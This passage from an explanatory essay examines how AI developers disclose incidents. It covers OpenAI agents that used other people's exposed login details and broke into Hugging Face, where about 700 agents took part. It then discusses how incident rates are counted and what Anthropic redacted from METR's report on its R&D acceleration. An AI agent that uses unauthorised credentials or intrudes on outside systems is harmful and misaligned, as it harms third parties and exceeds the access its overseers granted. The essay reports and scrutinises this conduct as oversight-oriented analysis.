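Philadelphia police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", the word Albanese also used for how OpenAI had notified his government. The harm was small in both cases, but neither victim had noticed anything wrong, so both depended entirely on the developer to tell them.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, and OpenAI admitted fault within days of Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI says its own security team had also discovered unusual activity, but according to an August article in Fortune (2026), it apparently did not know that its agents had hacked an outsider until Hugging Face said so. The public record therefore includes only incidents that a victim caught or that a developer found and chose to reveal. In September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing such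 cases, which may make the record more complete.

### Counting incidents

OpenAI wrote in July that it had found "a small number of cases" in which its models used other people's exposed login details. It reported four affected accounts in the Hugging Face incident and "a few" in other tests, but didn't say how many runs it had checked. A later description of its review gave a rough figure of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving.

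Dividing the number of cases by all runs may understate the risk, because many of those runs may have had no way to reach an outside system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company finds 20 cases in two billion runs, or one in 100 million. If only one run in 10,000 could reach an outside system, all 20 cases came from just 200,000 runs, a rate of one in 10,000. The company would need to publish the number of runs that could reach an outside system before anyone could estimate the risk of giving an agent internet access.

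The rate also depends on whether one counts incidents or agents. Describing the break-in at Hugging Face as "one incident in billions of runs" leaves out that about 700 agents took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test, so somewhere between 0.7% and 7% of them joined in. That range is not a rate for ordinary use, because many of the agents had unintentionally been given an impossible task and they influenced one another.

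### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

In November METR published an investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, after spending about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. They point out that the public otherwise gets most of its information about such risks from the companies themselves.

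Readers can see METR's conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's stated reason was that this was "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, because details of how a company doubled its speed would help its rivals, and anyone who fears a race between AI companies should not want them to spread. But the redactions would also protect a commercial lead two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart.

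Anthropic did not use its power to silence criticism. METR published its main conclusions, said that important evidence was missing, and listed in a table what it could and could not discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low. It also wrote that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, a finding that a company is unlikely to welcome just before a share sale.

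The redactions matter more here than they would have in the Hugging Face case, where the victim had its own records and the basic facts did not depend on METR. Only Anthropic has the data on its research speed. METR also says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Other experts might interpret that evidence differently, but they have not been able to see it.
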